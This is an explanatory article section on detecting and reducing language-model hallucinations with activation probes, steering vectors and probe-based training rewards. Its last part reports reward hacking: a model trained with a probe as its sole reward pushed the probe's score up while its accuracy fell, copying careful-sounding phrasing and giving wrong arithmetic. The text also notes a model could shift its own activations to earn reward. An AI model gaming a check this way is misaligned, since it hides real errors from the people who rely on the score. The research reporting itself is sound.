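There is still some signal at the start of the answer, and a system could use it to search for documents before answering. The entropy of the model's first-token probabilities is available at the same moment, because the model computes them from the last token of the prompt. Roy and colleagues say that output-based methods can't work this early, which is true of confidence in a finished answer but not of this entropy. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compares a probe with first-token entropy at predicting whether any of six answers to a question would be correct. The probe's AUROC was higher by 0.15 in a Llama model and 0.11 in a Gemma model, but in a Qwen model the two were equal at 0.88. First-token entropy is therefore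 a sensible baseline for any monitor that reads the prompt.

### Steering that made summaries repeat themselves

O'Neill and colleagues changed how often Gemma-2-2B hallucinated by adding the direction from their observer-model probe at layer 10, once, as the model began to summarise a news article. They generated 128 summaries at each steering strength, and GPT-4.1 judged whether each summary contained anything the article didn't support.

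At the strongest positive setting, 86 per cent of the summaries contained a hallucination and under 5 per cent contained repeated passages. At the strongest negative setting, 35 per cent contained a hallucination, but 84 per cent contained repeated passages. A summary that repeats itself has less room for invented details. The probe's direction partly measures novelty, so steering along it may mainly change how much new material the model adds.

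This is good evidence that the direction affects what the model writes, and it shows that a single intervention at one layer can be enough. The result is consistent with the failure on trivia because the tasks differ. A summariser can avoid contextual hallucinations by staying close to the article in its prompt. A model that gives A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 has to produce the correct year, 1882, and adding less new material won't supply it.

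### A medical test with random neurons for comparison

Vankadaru and colleagues included the comparison with random steering that Roy and colleagues' test lacked. They tested three medical models and Llama-3.1-8B on four sets of medical questions, with about 21,000 answers per model. The neurons they studied were the 11,008 to 14,336 units in one layer's feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. The best probes had AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.86, and 500 random neurons did almost as well as the most informative ones.

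They then steered the model using the neurons most associated with hallucination, the direction of greatest variance, or the difference of means, and tested the effect on held-out questions. Changing the selected neurons shifted the model's output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Stronger steering did not make the answers more accurate, and none of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant benefit over the controls after correction for multiple tests.

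Some of these tests had little chance of detecting a benefit because their held-out sets contained fewer than 50 wrong answers. The shifts were also so small that the steering may have been too weak throughout the range tested.

The medical probes may also have been detecting the type of question rather than hallucination. Meditron's error rate was 74 per cent on one set of exam questions and 5 per cent on one set of questions about research abstracts, and the main scores appear to pool all four sets. Predicting errors only from which set a question came from would give an AUROC of 0.77 for Meditron and 0.76 for PMC-LLaMA, almost as high as the probes' 0.80 and 0.77. Within the two exam sets, Meditron's probes scored only 0.61 and 0.58. Steering along a direction that mostly separates exam questions from other questions can't be expected to correct the answers. Detecting question type would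 also help to explain why random neurons worked so well, since the type of question probably affects many neurons.

Llama is a better test because predicting from the dataset alone would give an AUROC of only 0.67, compared with the probe's 0.86. Its probes also scored at least 0.78 within each dataset. Steering brought no significant benefit on Llama either.

### Why a direction can predict errors without causing them

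A monitor only needs a direction along which right and wrong answers differ. Steering needs one that later layers respond to in the right way. Suppose later layers decide whether to refuse according to the activation's projection onto a direction u, and the monitor reads a direction w, with both of length 1. Adding α times w changes that projection by

α(w·u) = α cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two directions. If they are at right angles, the push has no effect on refusal in this simple model, however accurate the monitor is.

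*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) compared two directions in the activations of four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The first separated made-up entities from real ones perfectly (an AUROC of 1) from layer 5 onwards, but steering along it barely changed the models' behaviour. The second, a direction for refusal, changed their behaviour but was a weak detector. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.12 to 0.20.

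The cosine between the detection and refusal directions is 0.16, so a push along the detection direction has 16 per cent of the effect on refusal that the same push along the refusal direction would have. Rotating the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction raises this to 41 per cent. With this rotation, one type of refusal rose from 13 to 60 per cent in the paper's held-out test. According to the paper, steering along the original direction made fabrication worse because it strengthened a mechanism that copies the entity's name into the output.

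Ferrando and colleagues showed in steering tests that other directions for unfamiliar names do affect refusal. Each direction that works as a detector therefore has to be tested separately to see if it can also steer.

Because of how a probe learns its weights, steering along them can also change properties of the text unrelated to its accuracy. In the earlier example of Fisher's discriminant, the probe subtracted a measure of formality to remove noise from its score. Steering along the same weights would also change how formal the text is, and there is no reason to expect that change to make it more accurate.

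Even a direction that did affect accuracy might not correct a particular mistake. It is the same vector for every question, so it can't contain Milne's birth year. Adding the vector could help if the model has stored the right year and becomes more likely to retrieve it. Otherwise, the best result is an answer that expresses uncertainty.

### Using probes as training rewards

Instead of pushing the activations while the model writes, a developer can use a probe to train the model to write differently. In *Features as Rewards*, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire did this with Gemma-3-12B. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that receive a high reward. Checking facts during training is expensive, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro label examples using web search and trained probes to imitate its verdicts. The system works in four steps:

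1. One probe finds each checkable claim in a long answer.
2. A second probe judges whether the claim is a hallucination.
3. If it is, the model decides whether to keep, retract or correct the claim, and writes a short addition to the answer.
4. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. Their scores become the main part of the reward.

In one example the researchers selected, the model credited a 1995 paper on a planet's discovery to "andro Bartolini". It then interrupted itself, wrote that no such astronomer had published the discovery, and named Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz instead.

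The reward probes read activations from a frozen copy of the original model as it processes text written by the model in training, so only the text can change the score. If the probes read the training model's own activations, the model in training could learn to shift them and earn a higher reward without improving its text. It could still learn to write text that the probes score too highly, so the reward also depends on whether the original model rates the addition as clear and relevant.

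The complete system produced 58 per cent fewer hallucinations than the original model. That figure requires the probes to keep running after training and to choose among 32 versions of each addition. For every 100 hallucinations by the original model, the reduction breaks down as follows:

- Training alone prevented 10. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it didn't achieve this by saying less.
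- Placing the retractions and corrections in the answer prevented another 35, because the model made fewer errors in the text that followed.
- Retracting or correcting individual claims dealt with 13 more, and 42 remained.

Placing corrections in the text has much of its effect even without training. Goodfire's blog post on *Features as Rewards* reports that this reduced hallucinations by 24.9 per cent in the original model, with the same probes choosing where to intervene. A correction probably makes the model more careful in the rest of the answer, and it stops later claims from building on the mistake.

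At the threshold the system used, 85 per cent of its alarms were correct, and it caught 56 per cent of the hallucinations. This precision is much higher than in the examples at the start of this section, partly because the threshold was stricter and probably also because the prompts elicited many invented details. Of the hallucinations it caught, the system corrected 22 per cent, properly retracted 36 per cent and left 42 per cent unresolved.

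Computing the rewards with probes cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. Most standard benchmark scores barely changed, although the MMLU score fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Answers with many or severe interruptions occasionally became incoherent.

The same kind of Gemini pipeline provided the training labels and measured the final hallucination rate. If Gemini often failed to find evidence for obscure but true claims, the model could have improved its score by avoiding or retracting such claims. The researchers checked samples of the labels by hand, but a test with independent human fact-checkers would be more convincing.

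### When the probe is the whole reward

A student project at Stanford, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), shows how this kind of training can fail. Yeung and Ramaswamy trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on arithmetic puzzles, such as making 62 from 97, 11 and 46 (97 − 46 + 11). A linear probe at the end of the model's reasoning predicted whether its next answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.98. When they used the probe to choose which half of the problems to answer, accuracy was 98 per cent.

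They then made the probe's score the only reward. Over 100 training steps, the score rose to 0.99 while accuracy fell from 57 to 32 per cent. In a second run, which started from a less trained model, every response eventually used at least three stock features such as "let me" and "step by step", compared with 15 per cent after ordinary training. One of these responses gave (62 − 58) × (89 − 68) as a way to make 25, but it equals 84. Careful-looking reasoning was associated with correct answers in the probe's training data, so the model could earn the reward by imitating the style.

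Yeung and Ramaswamy's set-up differed from Goodfire's. The probe read a reference copy of the model, but they replaced that copy with the latest version every round, so changes to the model's activations could also raise the reward. They also had no separate ratings of the text and used a far smaller model. The two studies don't show which of these differences mattered most.

Multiplying the probe's score by an exact check of the arithmetic prevented the collapse, because a wrong answer could then get a reward of at most 0.1. Factual claims have no equally easy check. Goodfire's extra ratings cover clarity and relevance, so a fluent, relevant but false correction could still get a high reward if the probe missed the error. A developer who trains this way can limit the risk by regularly checking a sample of the new text against outside sources, and by stopping if the probe's scores keep rising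 while accuracy doesn't.
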